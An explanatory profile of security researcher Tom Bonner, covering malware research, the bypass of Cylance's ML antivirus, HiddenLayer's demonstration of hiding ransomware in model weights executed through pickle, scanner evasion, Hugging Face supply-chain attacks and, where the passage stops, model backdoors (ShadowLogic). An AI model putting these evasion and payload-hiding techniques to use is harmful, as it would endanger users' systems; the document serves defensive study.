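# Tom Bonner: from malware research to leading research at HiddenLayer

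## What posts has Tom Bonner held, and how did he come to HiddenLayer?

Tom Bonner is a security researcher based in Britain. He analysed malware for about two decades before joining HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security for AI systems, where he became VP of Research. He moved from studying attacks on ordinary computers to studying attacks that travel inside AI models, and brought the habits of malware research with him. At Cylance and BlackBerry he took apart the tools of the hacking group OceanLotus and worked on a book about Cobalt Strike, an attack-simulation tool that real attackers often misuse. At HiddenLayer he and his colleagues hid ransomware in an AI model in 2022 and later described ShadowLogic, a way to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

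Malware is software written to harm a computer's owner or to act against the owner's wishes. Its payload is the part of an attack that does the attacker's work after delivery. Threat research means finding, taking apart and tracing malware and the groups that use it. An AI model's weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and uses to compute its output. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they get from someone else, such as a downloaded AI model. Bonner and his colleague Marta Janus argued in *Malice in Chains*, a 2024 OWASP conference talk in Lisbon, that models could be used this way, since companies were taking ready-made ones from public collections and seldom checking them as they would check other software.

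### Two decades of malware

Bonner started in security around 2001. In a May 2019 CyberWire podcast interview, *Steganography enables sophisticated OceanLotus payloads*, he described his work as a daily game of cat and mouse with attackers and said he had been doing it for eighteen years. The biography for his 2024 Lisbon talk credits him with over two decades in the field, which is consistent with that date.

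The Org's *Tom Bonner*, a profile in an online directory of company staff, has the fullest list of his posts and places him in Milton Keynes. His background was in software development and malware detection, and he held several positions at Norman Shark, part of the Norwegian antivirus business Norman, where he worked on detecting and analysing malware. At Promon, a Norwegian company that protects mobile apps, he was chief technology officer and vice president of threat research. He then worked as a security consultant at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Promon probably came between Norman and HP, but The Org gives no dates, and the shorter biography from Lisbon lists Norman, HP, Cylance and BlackBerry without Promon.

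The dates of Bonner's posts are clearer from his time at Cylance, an American company that sold antivirus software built around machine learning. He was its director of threat research when he spoke to CyberWire in May 2019. BlackBerry, the former phone maker, had bought the firm earlier that year for $1.4 billion, and it now traded as BlackBerry Cylance. His move from Cylance to BlackBerry was therefore at least partly a change in the company's ownership.

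His title changed. Information Security Buzz's *Articles and Comments By Tom Bonner* lists him as Distinguished Threat Researcher above his September 2020 comments on Emotet, a widespread strain of malware. He had the same title in BlackBerry's *Finding Beacons in the Dark*, an online discussion of the Cobalt Strike book, which BlackBerry (2021) announced in October 2021. No dated source places him at BlackBerry after that.

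### The way round Cylance's model

HiddenLayer traces its origin to Cylance in the summer of 2019, when Bonner worked there. Cylance's main product, PROTECT, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, explained the design to Vice for *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). The engine, trained on about a billion files, examined about four million features of a file, including its size, its structure and how random its contents were. It then gave the file a score from -1,000 (worst) to 1,000. Its appeal was that it could catch malware nobody had seen before, whereas older products could detect a new sample only after someone had analysed it and sent out a description.

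Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber, bought a copy and took it apart to learn which features counted most. They found that Cylance had given special treatment to certain families of legitimate programs, including an online game, to avoid false alarms. They copied strings (short runs of text) from the game's files and added them to the end of known malware. The engine changed its verdict even though the malicious code was the same. The score of Mimikatz, a popular hacking tool, went from -799 to 998, and that of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from -1,000 to 545.

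They then tried the trick on 384 more malicious files, and about 84 percent got through. They also ran malware on a virtual machine with PROTECT switched on, and the product did not recognise the behaviour of programs whose files had evaded detection.

Cylance denied that this was a universal bypass and said the technique got past one of several components "in certain circumstances", according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. That is hard to reconcile with Cylance's own tests. The CERT Coordination Center's official notice on the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reports that Cylance produced a working bypass half the time. CERT put the researchers' success rate at about 85 percent and judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

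Skylight published on July 18 without warning Cylance first, though it withheld the name of the game. Cylance began sending out a fix on July 21. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model so that a few features could no longer dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT expected the fix to stop the particular strings Skylight had used, but not to solve the whole problem, because the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough room to evade the model, and because the same method would probably work on other security products that relied on machine learning. The second point is more or less the business case for HiddenLayer, which was founded three years later.

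### HiddenLayer's version of the story

HiddenLayer gives a more dramatic account on its company page. It says "attackers" used an inference attack to exploit Cylance's model for Windows programs, and could then make files that would evade detection and infect every Cylance customer. By its account, HiddenLayer's three founders, Christopher "Tito" Sestito, Jim Ballard and Tanner Burns, faced the attack firsthand and saw it as the next stage of computer crime.

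The company does not name Skylight. The year and the Windows model match, though, and so does a retelling on a page from ReversingLabs, a software-security firm, in which "threat actors" publish a universal bypass to the world. It is very probably the same event, and if so, "attackers" is the wrong word for two researchers who bought the product and went to the press. Neither CERT nor Vice reported that any criminal had used the method on a customer. (From inside Cylance the difference may have felt small, since the company had no notice and its customers were exposed until the fix reached them.)

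Other parts of HiddenLayer's account are more convincing. The claim about every customer is plausible because customers who ran the same model shared its weaknesses, so a file that evaded one installation could be expected to evade the rest. The success rates of 50 or 85 percent measure how many files got through. The term "inference attack" fits less well. Sestito defined inference, in SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform*, as using a model's inputs and outputs to learn how it makes decisions. Skylight could see the scores in the product's log file, but much of its work was ordinary reverse engineering of a program it had bought. The founders spent months on the repair in the ReversingLabs version, although the first patch was released three days after publication. Both can be true, given CERT's view of how much the patch left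 unfixed.

In spring 2023, Sestito told the podcast Sales Bluebird that he had been Cylance's vice president of research and intelligence at the time, and that he and his co-founders had led the response. Afterwards they agreed that everyone who put machine learning into a product would face the same problem. Sestito stayed at Cylance for about a year and a half after BlackBerry bought it. The three then worked together at Agari, an email-security firm, and at Qualys, which sells security software to businesses, before founding HiddenLayer in March 2022. HiddenLayer (2022) announced the launch that July, with $6 million of seed money in a round led by the investment firm Ten Eleven Ventures.

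Bonner is not one of the founders. As director of threat research he presumably worked close to Sestito, and it would be surprising if he had not known about a flaw of this kind, but the published accounts of the response credit the founders and do not mention him. He did not follow them to Agari and Qualys, and was still at BlackBerry in the autumn of 2021.

### Joining HiddenLayer

Bonner had joined HiddenLayer by August 23, 2022, when HiddenLayer (2022) announced a research team called Synaptic Adversarial Intelligence (SAI) and quoted him as senior director of adversarial machine learning research. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to fool, corrupt or steal AI models, and of how to prevent it. The company dates from March 2022, so he most likely joined between March and August. His old ties to Cylance are the obvious explanation for the move, though no account of his hiring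 confirms it.

The announcement suggests what the company wanted from a malware analyst. Most earlier research on attacks against AI had been mathematical and aimed at making algorithms cope with hostile input. The SAI team would also study how people build, package and deploy models, and look for weaknesses in the surrounding software. Its members had backgrounds in malware detection, reverse engineering, incident response and data science. In a post introducing the team, Bonner promised material that would "empower attackers and defenders alike", although the company sells defence.

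### The people he works with

Eoin Wickens had worked with Bonner at BlackBerry as a threat researcher and took part in the same discussion of the Cobalt Strike book, which he co-wrote. He has a computer science degree from Cork Institute of Technology, according to The Enterprisers Project's *Eoin Wickens*, and worked in threat intelligence and malware reverse engineering before turning to AI. He was first a senior researcher at HiddenLayer and is now its director of threat intelligence. SANS's *Eoin Wickens*, a speaker profile, lists the same title, along with talks at DEF CON's AI Village and several other security conferences.

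Marta Janus came to the field by accident. She did not own a computer until her twenties and has a master's degree in archaeology. When a virus infected her computer while she was a student at the University of Lodz in Poland, she taught herself enough about operating systems and reverse engineering to remove it, she told SC Media in *How Hidden Layer's Marta Janus is safeguarding AI from adversaries*. She later worked as a senior security researcher at Kaspersky Lab and then joined Cylance, where Dark Reading's *Marta Janus* lists her as senior principal threat researcher. After more than a decade working on malware, she had to teach herself how attackers can use AI to deliver it. She is a principal security researcher at HiddenLayer.

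Many others also moved to HiddenLayer from Cylance or BlackBerry. Jim Simpson, BlackBerry's director of threat intelligence and the third speaker on the Cobalt Strike book, is now a principal intelligence analyst at HiddenLayer. Andrew Davis, its chief data scientist, trained malware-detection models at Cylance and at the security firms Sophos and Elastic, according to HiddenLayer. David Liebson, an engineer, had built the software at Cylance and BlackBerry that reads files and extracts features for the machine-learning classifiers. The Org dates his move to 2022. Matt Wolff, formerly Cylance's chief data scientist, is an adviser to HiddenLayer. The company's research arm began largely with people who had hunted malware for Cylance or built its malware-detection models.

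Bonner has also worked with other colleagues. The security newsletter tl;dr sec lists him with Ryan Tracey and Kasimir Schulz for a 2024 AI Village talk on attacking the AI built into a popular family of security cameras.

The old group also shares a patent. US patent 12,314,380, dated May 2025, lists Bonner with Wickens, Janus and HiddenLayer's founders. It covers scanning AI models for threats, much as antivirus software scans ordinary files. In 2023, Sestito had described the company's scanner as an antivirus for models and said that existing security products did not look inside model files at all. The patent establishes that Bonner contributed to the invention, but not how well the scanner works.

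### The company's size, and Bonner's present role

HiddenLayer has grown since then, by its own figures. On September 2, 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) announced a $100 million funding round led by the investment firm Delta-v Capital and reported more than 50 new platform customers over the preceding year. SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* put the total raised since 2022 at over $155 million. The company credits its researchers with 39 granted patents and 65 pending, up from the 25 and 56 that Pearcy (2025) reported in *Inside HiddenLayer's Research Team* in November 2025. Pearcy, writing on HiddenLayer's own site, also called the team the largest of its kind in the industry, with more than 150 years of combined experience, but gave no headcount for comparison.

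It is less clear than before whether Bonner still leads that team. In June 2024 he was VP of Research, responsible for a group of researchers from several disciplines, and HiddenLayer's company page still listed him under that title in January 2026. In May 2026 his profile on The Org was headed "SVP Of Research" (senior vice president), but the text below called him VP. The difference could reflect a promotion not yet added to the text, or a mistake. In an undated HiddenLayer biography, the co-founder Ballard is described as overseeing the research team. Ballard may have been Bonner's superior, or the two may have held the job at different times.

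By September 2026, Bonner was missing from HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, a page that introduces ten members of the research team. Lack of space probably doesn't explain his absence, since the page includes the other five people the company had listed with him in January as the SAI team (Janus, Wickens, Tracey, Schulz and Kieran Evans). But his absence does not show that he left. The company may have chosen to present its working researchers and leave out the executive above them, and Ballard and Burns are missing too. The last title HiddenLayer itself is known to have given him is VP of Research, in January 2026.

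## What did he find as a malware researcher at Cylance and BlackBerry?

Bonner's best-documented malware research concerns OceanLotus, a hacking group that some security firms call APT32. The group breaks into companies in many industries and has also targeted foreign governments, dissidents and journalists. The security firm FireEye judged that the group's operations matched Vietnamese state interests, according to the *APT32* entry in Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware. Bonner said in Threatpost's *OceanLotus APT Uses Steganography to Shroud Payloads* that most of the group's targets were in Southeast Asia.

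Cylance published its reports on OceanLotus under a team's name, so it is hard to say which findings were his. He gave interviews about the first two reports and referred to a decoding program published with the second as "my script", which suggests he did some of the analysis.

### Roland, Remy and Splinter

In the last quarter of 2017, Cylance staff investigating a break-in found several backdoors that OceanLotus had written itself. A backdoor is a program that lets an attacker return to a computer at will. *The SpyRATs of OceanLotus*, which BlackBerry Cylance published in autumn 2018, covers three of these backdoors. The researchers named them Roland, Remy and Splinter after famous rodents, because "RAT" is short for "remote access trojan", a program that lets an attacker control an infected computer from a distance. In an interview with TechSpective, Bonner described how OceanLotus could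 secretly stream video from its victims' machines.

OceanLotus had adapted the tools to the organisation it was attacking. Roland imitated software components that the victim's own developers had written, so anyone who found the file would probably have taken it for an in-house program. (TechSpective's columnist says all three tools used this disguise, but BlackBerry Cylance reported it only for Roland.) The group also largely tailored how its tools communicated with their operators. Some sent raw data over a direct connection, while others could pass through the proxy servers that many companies use for web traffic. A defender who had learned to recognise the traffic at one victim might therefore miss it at the next.

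The programs shared a lot of code with one another and with older OceanLotus malware. The researchers inferred that a well-funded team was reusing code from its own library. OceanLotus also used ready-made tools, especially Beacon, the remote-control program that comes with Cobalt Strike. Much of the malware ran only in memory, leaving no file on disk for antivirus software to scan.

### A payload hidden in a picture

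Cylance kept watching the group. In late 2018, while reviewing the malware from one campaign, Bonner's team found an unfamiliar loader, a small program that fetches and starts another one. It was trying to read data from PNG image files. The team obtained copies of the images and found that they contained the next stage of the attack. BlackBerry Cylance then published *OceanLotus APT Group Leveraging Steganography* in April 2019.

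Steganography is the practice of hiding data inside other data, such as a picture, so that nobody notices it. Bonner explained OceanLotus's version to CyberWire that May. Each pixel in a digital picture has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each number runs from 0 to 255 and takes up one byte, or eight bits. The lowest bits barely affect the colour, so OceanLotus replaced the lowest three bits of the red and green values and the lowest two of the blue with its own data. Each pixel therefore held one byte of the payload. A red value of 200 could end up anywhere from 200 to 207, and a blue value could change by at most 3, shifts that the human eye would generally miss.

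A picture could therefore hold as many bytes as it had pixels. One that is 200 pixels wide and 200 high, for example, can hold 40,000 bytes, so 260,000 bytes of a 300,000-byte payload would not fit.

OceanLotus had this problem with one of its two pictures, which showed Kaito Kuroba, a gentleman thief from a Japanese manga series. The picture was too small, and most of the payload ended up appended to the end of the file. Bonner thought this was probably an accident. The other picture, apparently taken from a website of inspirational quotes, was larger and held its whole payload in the pixels.

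Bonner told Threatpost that a picture carrying a payload would be "virtually indistinguishable" from the original. That is true of its appearance, but the appended data must have made the manga file unusually large for a picture of its dimensions, and data added after the end of a picture is much easier to find than altered pixels.

Dell SecureWorks had already described the same general technique in Stegoloader, malware that downloaded a PNG picture from a legitimate website and collected hidden code from the lowest bit of the pixels' colours. Bonner's team found that OceanLotus was using a new, custom-made version that packed more into each pixel. In October 2019, BlackBerry (2019) also reported malware hidden in WAV audio files, sometimes in the lowest bits. Some of the files played music with no audible fault, and others produced only static. Their payloads included a program for mining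 cryptocurrency and another that gave an attacker remote access.

### Why scanners missed it

OceanLotus usually got in by phishing, then put the loader and the picture on the victim's machine. It did not send the picture by email, and the victim never had to open it. In one version, the loader posed as a component of McAfee's antivirus software, and a genuine McAfee program loaded it.

The loader collected the hidden bits and reassembled the payload. It decrypted the result with AES, a standard encryption method, and removed a simpler layer of disguise. This produced a small piece of code that unpacked another program, which unpacked another, with more decryption and decompression at each step. The module that took orders from the attackers started last. These later stages all ran in memory.

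A scanner could examine only two files on the disk, an ordinary-looking picture and a loader that did very little. The later stages all ran inside the same program's memory, which Bonner said often makes them hard for security software to detect. Steganography detection tools recognised only certain ways of storing data, and he believed that OceanLotus had designed its method with those tools in mind. Even a tool that extracted the right bits would have got only encrypted data. The key was in the loader, which Bonner's team had but a scanner examining only the picture would not.

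OceanLotus had also padded the code in memory with meaningless instructions, which Bonner said were there largely "to annoy analysts". The padding did not delay his team for long, because most of it sat between two recognisable instructions and an analyst could learn to skip it.

At first the pictures delivered two of the group's own backdoors. One was an updated version of Remy, and the other, Denes, hid its communications in the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. BlackBerry Cylance warned that the group could easily swap in other payloads. By the time of the CyberWire interview a few weeks later, Bonner had seen the group use the same style of loader and the same pictures to deliver Cobalt Strike Beacon.

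### Bonner's views on attackers and defences

Bonner did not expect his script for extracting the hidden payloads to stay useful for long. He told CyberWire that it would be "very trivial" for OceanLotus to change its method and break the script. He also assumed that people who wanted to break into a particular organisation would probably succeed, so he recommended software that records what programs do on a computer and lets defenders search those records after an attacker gets past the first defences. Cylance sold such a product, and he called his plug for it "shameless". But the advice follows from his findings, since the picture and the loader revealed little until they ran.

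Many people said that the Vietnamese state sponsored OceanLotus, and he was "happy to go with that", but he was more interested in how the group's tools worked.

In May 2019, he said that everything the group developed was of a high standard. But in July 2019, BlackBerry Cylance's researchers rated the overall quality of Ratsnif, one of the group's tools, as poor. Their *Threat Spotlight* examined four samples, three from 2016 and one from 2018, which could record a network's traffic, reroute it through the attacker's machine and forge the answers to address lookups. The tool had gone undetected for more than two years, probably because OceanLotus had used it so little.

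### Cylance's claim of early detection

Cylance also used the OceanLotus research to promote its antivirus product. After interviewing Bonner, TechSpective's columnist wrote that the product had been able to detect every variant in the 2018 report for more than two years, and some for as long as three. If so, a customer who had installed it two years earlier and never updated it would still have been safe from these attacks. The wording is the columnist's, so it is unclear how much of the claim came from Bonner.

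If the figures are right, they are good evidence for the product's central idea, that a machine-learning model can learn patterns general enough to detect malware that was not yet known when the model was trained. But the column does not give the number of files tested or how often the same model raised false alarms on harmless programs. The claim also covers only the tools Cylance already knew about, which excludes any OceanLotus malware that the model missed and nobody else found.

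Less than a year after the report, Skylight bypassed Cylance's model. This doesn't refute the earlier claim, because Skylight's two researchers had changed their files specifically to fool this model. It also isn't evidence that OceanLotus ever did the same. The early-detection figures describe how the model handled malware whose developers had apparently not worked out how to fool it, and the bypass showed that someone who studied the model could do so with little effort. For a group like OceanLotus, the bypass seems to me the more relevant test. Bonner thought the group's developers understood how the security industry worked and how researchers were tracking them, and he expected them to be able to defeat his script with a small change.

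### *Finding Beacons in the Dark*

Cobalt Strike kept turning up in the OceanLotus investigations, and many other attackers used it too, often as pirated or leaked copies. Its Beacon program can record keystrokes, take screenshots, and steal passwords and files. When BlackBerry announced its book on Cobalt Strike in October 2021, it cited other researchers' finding that criminal use had risen 161 percent in a year.

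Beacon receives commands from a control server, which Cobalt Strike calls a Team Server. BlackBerry's researchers built an automated system to search the internet for these servers, download Beacon programs from them, and extract the programs' settings. Steve Miller, a researcher at the security firm Stairwell, recounted in BlackBerry's *All Your Beacon Are Belong to Us* that the project started as a way to detect Cobalt Strike and grew from there. One attraction was that defenders might find a server before its owner sent any phishing emails.

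The settings could also connect attacks that had seemed unrelated. Elastic's *Extracting Cobalt Strike Beacon Configurations*, which recommends the BlackBerry book for a deeper analysis, gives the public key as an example. Each Team Server has its own key pair and puts the public key in every Beacon it produces, so two Beacons with the same key found at different victims very probably came from the same server. This is somewhat weaker evidence that the same people carried out both attacks, since several attackers could share a server.

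In its announcement, BlackBerry did not give the number of servers the system had found. The company published technical traces from the book that could help defenders recognise an attack, in an online collection called *Threat Research and Intelligence*. They are sorted into 12 lists, each named after a criminal group or malware family, including the ransomware families Conti and Ryuk, the gang FIN7 and the Trickbot malware. Miller also noted from the settings that malware often communicates through ports 80, 443 and 8080, numbered channels used mainly for web traffic, because network equipment almost always leaves them open.

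Promoting an online discussion of the book with Bonner, Wickens and Simpson, BlackBerry called it the most comprehensive collection of intelligence on Team Servers ever produced. The security firm NCC Group ran a similar project, also finding servers and downloading their Beacons. It acknowledged in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* that it had missed servers that were well hidden or set not to hand out Beacons in this way. It also found it hard to distinguish some pirated copies from licensed ones. BlackBerry's method probably missed much the same kinds of servers, so it would have been better at finding careless attackers than careful ones.

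Cobalt Strike is still a current research subject. Malpedia lists reports from January, February and May 2026 on attacks that used it, and in October of that year the Dutch security firm Fox-IT released a collection of Beacons for other researchers to study.

Malpedia dates the book to November 16, 2021, and lists six authors: Dean Given, Eoin Wickens, Jim Simpson, Marta Janus, T.J. O'Leary and Tom Bonner. The names are alphabetical by first name, so Bonner's position doesn't indicate how much he wrote.

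## How did he and his colleagues show that an AI model can carry malware?

In December 2022, Bonner and two old colleagues hid ransomware inside an AI model, much as OceanLotus had hidden its payloads in pictures. In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) altered ResNet18, a small image classifier, so that the ransomware started as soon as someone loaded the model. They used PyTorch, a popular software library for building and running AI models. The victim did not have to start another program or give the model a picture to classify.

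The attacker first spreads the payload through the model's weights, where it does nothing on its own. The attacker then adds instructions to another part of the model to collect and run the payload.

### Hiding data in the weights

PyTorch usually stores each weight as a 32-bit number, in a form like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the rough size, and the other 23 give the digits. The last few of these 23 have very little effect on the weight's value, like the last decimal places of a long measurement.

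The team used a weight of -0.0078125 as an example. Changing all 23 bits almost doubles it, to about -0.0156. Changing only the last eight moves it by about 0.00000024, or 0.003 percent, and changing only the last three moves it by less than 0.00000001.

The largest layer of ResNet18 has 2,359,296 weights. Storing data in three bits of each weight makes room for about 885 kB, which is enough for many kinds of malware. Using eight bits would make room for 2.4 MB. ResNet18 is small by modern standards, and Wickens and colleagues noted that a single layer of some other models could hold more than 9 MB at three bits per weight.

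Bonner and his colleagues wrote that a model often works almost as well after malware is hidden in it, but they gave no before-and-after accuracy figures for ResNet18. *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) provides better evidence. It compared several ways of hiding malware in models, including the low-bit method from StegoNet, a 2020 research project. ResNet18 normally classified about 71 percent of test images correctly, and its score stayed within two percentage points of that with up to 7.1 MB of malware hidden by the low-bit method. With 12.8 MB, it dropped to 61 percent. MobileNet, a smaller model, fell from 71 percent to 0.2 percent with only 372 kB. The team's claim is therefore very plausible for ResNet18, but it doesn't hold for every model.

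### Running code when the model loads

PyTorch models traditionally use pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. Some of these instructions can call any Python function, which is useful for restoring complicated objects but also lets an attacker run his own code. Python's documentation has long carried the warning "Never unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source."

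The team added code to ResNet18's pickle file that checked each layer for a payload as PyTorch rebuilt it. When the code found the payload, it reassembled the bits and ran the ransomware in memory, without saving it to disk. Demonstrations of this kind usually just open the Windows calculator. The team chose Quantum, a ransomware strain that criminals were using at the time, because they hoped the destruction would make more of an impression on the people responsible for security. A video showed the ransomware running on a test machine.

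### How well was it tested?

The team wanted an attack that security products would miss, but the only scanner it named in its tests was fickling, a free tool from the security firm Trail of Bits for examining pickle files. Fickling flagged the first three methods the team tried for running code. The team then found a fourth that fickling missed, and reported it to Trail of Bits before publishing.

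Wickens and colleagues also wrote that antivirus products were "not doing a fantastic job" of detecting such code. They didn't say which products they had tried, so the claim is hard to check. Wang and colleagues had uploaded models with malware in their weights to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file, and none of the 58 engines flagged them. But those models had no added code to start the malware, so the result is little evidence of whether the engines would have caught the pickle part of HiddenLayer's attack.

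The payload itself is hard to find. The team's statistical tests had some success with plain scripts, but encrypted data looks random, as do the lowest bits of ordinary weights. The team therefore recommended looking for the code that runs when the model is loaded, and published a detection rule for suspicious pickle files. It also published working code for the attack.

### What was new

Most parts of the method were already known. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) introduced fickling and included a PyTorch model that, when loaded, listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. The firm had reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers that January. The maintainers said they would consider more warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure a model was trustworthy.

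Researchers had hidden malware in weights before. Wang and colleagues replaced most of each weight, instead of only the lowest bits, and fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB model while lowering its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But their method needed a separate program on the victim's computer to extract and run the malware, so the attacker already had to be able to run a program there, which is much of what an attack has to achieve.

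HiddenLayer's team removed that requirement by having the pickle file do the extraction. This was probably the team's main technical contribution, along with the gap it found in fickling, but it also made the attack depend on pickle. The weights can hide the ransomware, but the code that extracts it has to be somewhere Python will run it. A defender who loads the model without allowing such code to run stops the attack, however well the ransomware is hidden.

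### Bonner's advice in February 2023

Bonner and Wickens discussed the work in CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* (2023). Bonner said the attack was "pretty much in the domain of script kiddies", people who use attack tools that others have written. HiddenLayer had released such tools, but he said others had already published tools for abusing pickle and for hiding data in models.

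He was probably right that altering a model took little skill, but doing serious damage with it is harder. In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* noted that the attacker doesn't know what kind of machine the payload will run on, and that isolation and firewalls can limit the harm it does. The attacker also has to get the victim to load the file.

Bonner was more worried about the lack of signing and integrity checks. An integrity check shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. Without them, he said, a reputable vendor could pass an altered model on to its customers and nobody would be able to tell.

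He first advised against loading untrusted models. He then corrected himself and said that companies shouldn't really load any model downloaded from the internet on a corporate machine or in an expensive cloud system, where an attacker might use the hardware to mine cryptocurrency. He also recommended scanning models and watching how they behave in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. He said suppliers should provide a way to verify that a model is intact.

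HiddenLayer sells model scanning, and Bonner is named on its patent for it. In the interview, Wickens praised fickling, then mentioned HiddenLayer's scanner, saying it would be "silly" to pass up the chance. Most of Bonner's advice doesn't require a HiddenLayer product. His evidence of real attacks was limited. He said his team was just starting to see common attack tools, including Cobalt Strike, use pickle files to run code, but he didn't say how many cases they had seen or name any victims.

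### *Malice in Chains*

The team later extended the argument to other file formats. Janus, Bonner and Wickens are credited on the slides for *Malice in Chains* at the security conference CanSecWest 2024. In OWASP's abstract for the Lisbon version that June, Bonner and Janus wrote that models "are essentially code".

Whether a model can run an attacker's code depends on its format. According to the slides for *Malice in Chains*, models made with the Keras library and saved as HDF5 files can contain a "Lambda layer", which holds a custom Python function, so an attacker can insert a harmful one. In the mode companies normally use, TensorFlow's SavedModel format does not let an attacker run arbitrary code directly, but its built-in operations can read and write files. A model could therefore reveal a private file in its output or leave malware on the computer for something else to run later.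 For ONNX, a format meant to work with many libraries, the team knew of no way to run code, only a weakness that let a model reach files outside its own folder. This corrected the 2022 post, which had listed ONNX among the formats that could run code.

Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of AI models, developed safetensors, a format that stores weights without executable code. It also offered a service that automatically converted PyTorch models to the format, which required opening the original pickle file. The team described how an attacker could use a malicious model to run code inside the service, steal its access credentials, and then propose altered files to any repository on the site while posing as the official conversion program.

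### Attacks since then

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *PickleBall* that researchers had found models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of a computer, and that almost all the malicious models there used pickle. They also cited a study that found the rate of malicious model uploads had risen fivefold in one year.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes one of the largest recent cases, a fake copy of an OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found on May 7. Instead of relying on pickle, the attackers included instructions to run an accompanying script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. Before Hugging Face removed the repository, it reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000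 downloads in under 18 hours, although HiddenLayer thought the attackers had almost certainly inflated the figure.

This supports Bonner's warning about downloaded models, but it also suggests that attackers don't need anything as elaborate as the 2022 demonstration. The attackers copied a trusted name and asked people to run a script. A safer format for the weights would have made no difference, though a sandbox might have limited the damage.

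### Which recommendations have been adopted?

Software makers have adopted much of what the team recommended for file formats and signing, but the advice to avoid downloaded models has had little visible effect on users.

The biggest change to loading came with PyTorch 2.6, which by default blocks calls to functions outside a short approved list when it opens a pickle file. PyTorch called this "an important security improvement". *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by the developer mikaylagawarecki, cited a case in which an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had attacked the company's training systems partly through code in saved models. It did not mention HiddenLayer's work. With this setting on, PyTorch should block the code that the 2022 attack depended on.

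The restriction does not guarantee safety. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug that could let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code even in the safer mode. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. Kellas and colleagues also found that the restricted loader rejected at least one model in 219 of the 1,426 popular repositories they examined that offered only pickle models. Some libraries turn the restriction off.

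Safetensors is now well established, but the team can't take credit for it because it dates from September 2022, before the ransomware post. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* announced that the format had moved to the foundation that also hosts PyTorch. Pickle is still in use, though. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Many of these also offered a Safetensors version, but 21 percent of repositories had only pickle.

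Scanning is much more common than in 2022, when Hugging Face had only recently introduced it. The site now also shows results from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog. But scanners mostly look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, which is why the team could get past fickling. Kellas and colleagues also built two malicious models that evaded two leading scanners. They proposed using a library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need, and blocking the rest. In a test, their tool blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 percent of the 252 harmless ones. That is promising for security, but rejecting a fifth of harmless models would annoy a lot of users.

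HiddenLayer has had the most direct influence on signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models and checking the signatures. Wickens co-led the project with engineers from NVIDIA and Google, under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* confirms that the company signs every model in its catalogue. Accounts from July 2025 differ on Google's progress. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described signing as already integrated into Kaggle, Google's model site, but a few days later *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) reported that Google was still prototyping it.

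Signing is far from universal elsewhere. Publishers often sign only part of a release, such as the weights, and according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), open model collections rarely apply signatures to every file in a release. An attacker can then change the unsigned files. Pearcy argues for scanning models as well as signing them, because a valid signature doesn't show that a model was harmless when its publisher signed it. His argument is sound, though he was writing for a company that sells scanning.

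Compressed models are another gap. People who run a language model on their own computer often use a smaller copy made by someone other than the original developer, whose signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies. None recorded enough about how the files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly from that record alone. After investigating further, the researchers reproduced most of the files they tried from a handful of repositories, so the problem is largely missing records.

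Developers also seem to make little use of the protections they have. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe and found references to 3,757 of them in more than 5,000 public software projects. Flagged models are not necessarily malicious, since scanners also flag harmless pickle files. But Nguyen and colleagues analysed the common ways developers' code used these models and found no sign that it checked where a model had come from.

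## What is ShadowLogic, and how well have its claims held up?

In October 2024, *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024) described a way to change an AI model's answers without hiding malware in the model or attacking the victim's computer. In the 2022 demonstration, the model had delivered ransomware to the victim's computer.

They called the result a backdoor, though the word means something different here than in the OceanLotus reports. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a mark in a picture or a phrase in a message. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

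### A branch in the graph

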